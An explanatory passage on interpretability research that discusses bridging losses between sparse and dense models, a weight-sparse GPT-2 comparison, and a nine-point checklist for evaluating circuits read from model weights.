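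Gao and colleagues introduced the bridging loss to couple a sparse model to a dense one, so that each could continue from the other's activations. If the coupling is good, changing a readable part of the sparse model should have a predictable effect on the dense model. Such an effect would be more useful evidence than similar outputs, but it has the same limits as other interventions. The two models could also exchange the right information between layers and still process it differently within them.

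Yan and colleagues trained a weight-sparse version of GPT-2 small to compare with their SWD model. It had about the same number of nonzero weights and almost the same loss (3.45, compared with 3.44 for SWD), but took 2.9 billion training tokens, compared with about 21 million for SWD. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit they found in the weight-sparse model barely reduced performance or improved it. However, a single small run isn't enough to judge weight-sparse training in general.

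### A checklist for a circuit read from weights

1. **Which network do the weights belong to?** They may belong to the original, a transcoder, a converted model or a new model trained for the purpose. Unless they are the original's own weights, the claim needs evidence that connects the two networks.
2. **How well does the replacement work without error correction?** The answer should include the KL divergence as well as top-token agreement, and say how the researchers chose the prompts.
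3. **How much of the graph comes from error nodes?** The share of influence that traces back to the input tokens is more revealing than the share at each step.
4. **Did an intervention test more than one direct connection?** The effect should continue through at least one of the original model's MLP layers, at a strength the feature reaches on real text.
5. **Were the predictions fixed in advance?** Choosing the layer, the features and the strength after seeing the results makes success much easier.
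6. **Do the slopes match, especially on repeated text?** A feature that responds to one familiar passage may be the transcoder's own shortcut.
7. **Did the circuit predict anything surprising?** The best inputs are ones on which the circuit and a simpler explanation disagree.
8. **Does the connection survive another seed and another dataset?** If the features differ, the predicted effects should still agree.
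9. **Does the method beat a simple baseline?** The model's own neurons, random components and an ordinary matrix decomposition are all cheap to try.
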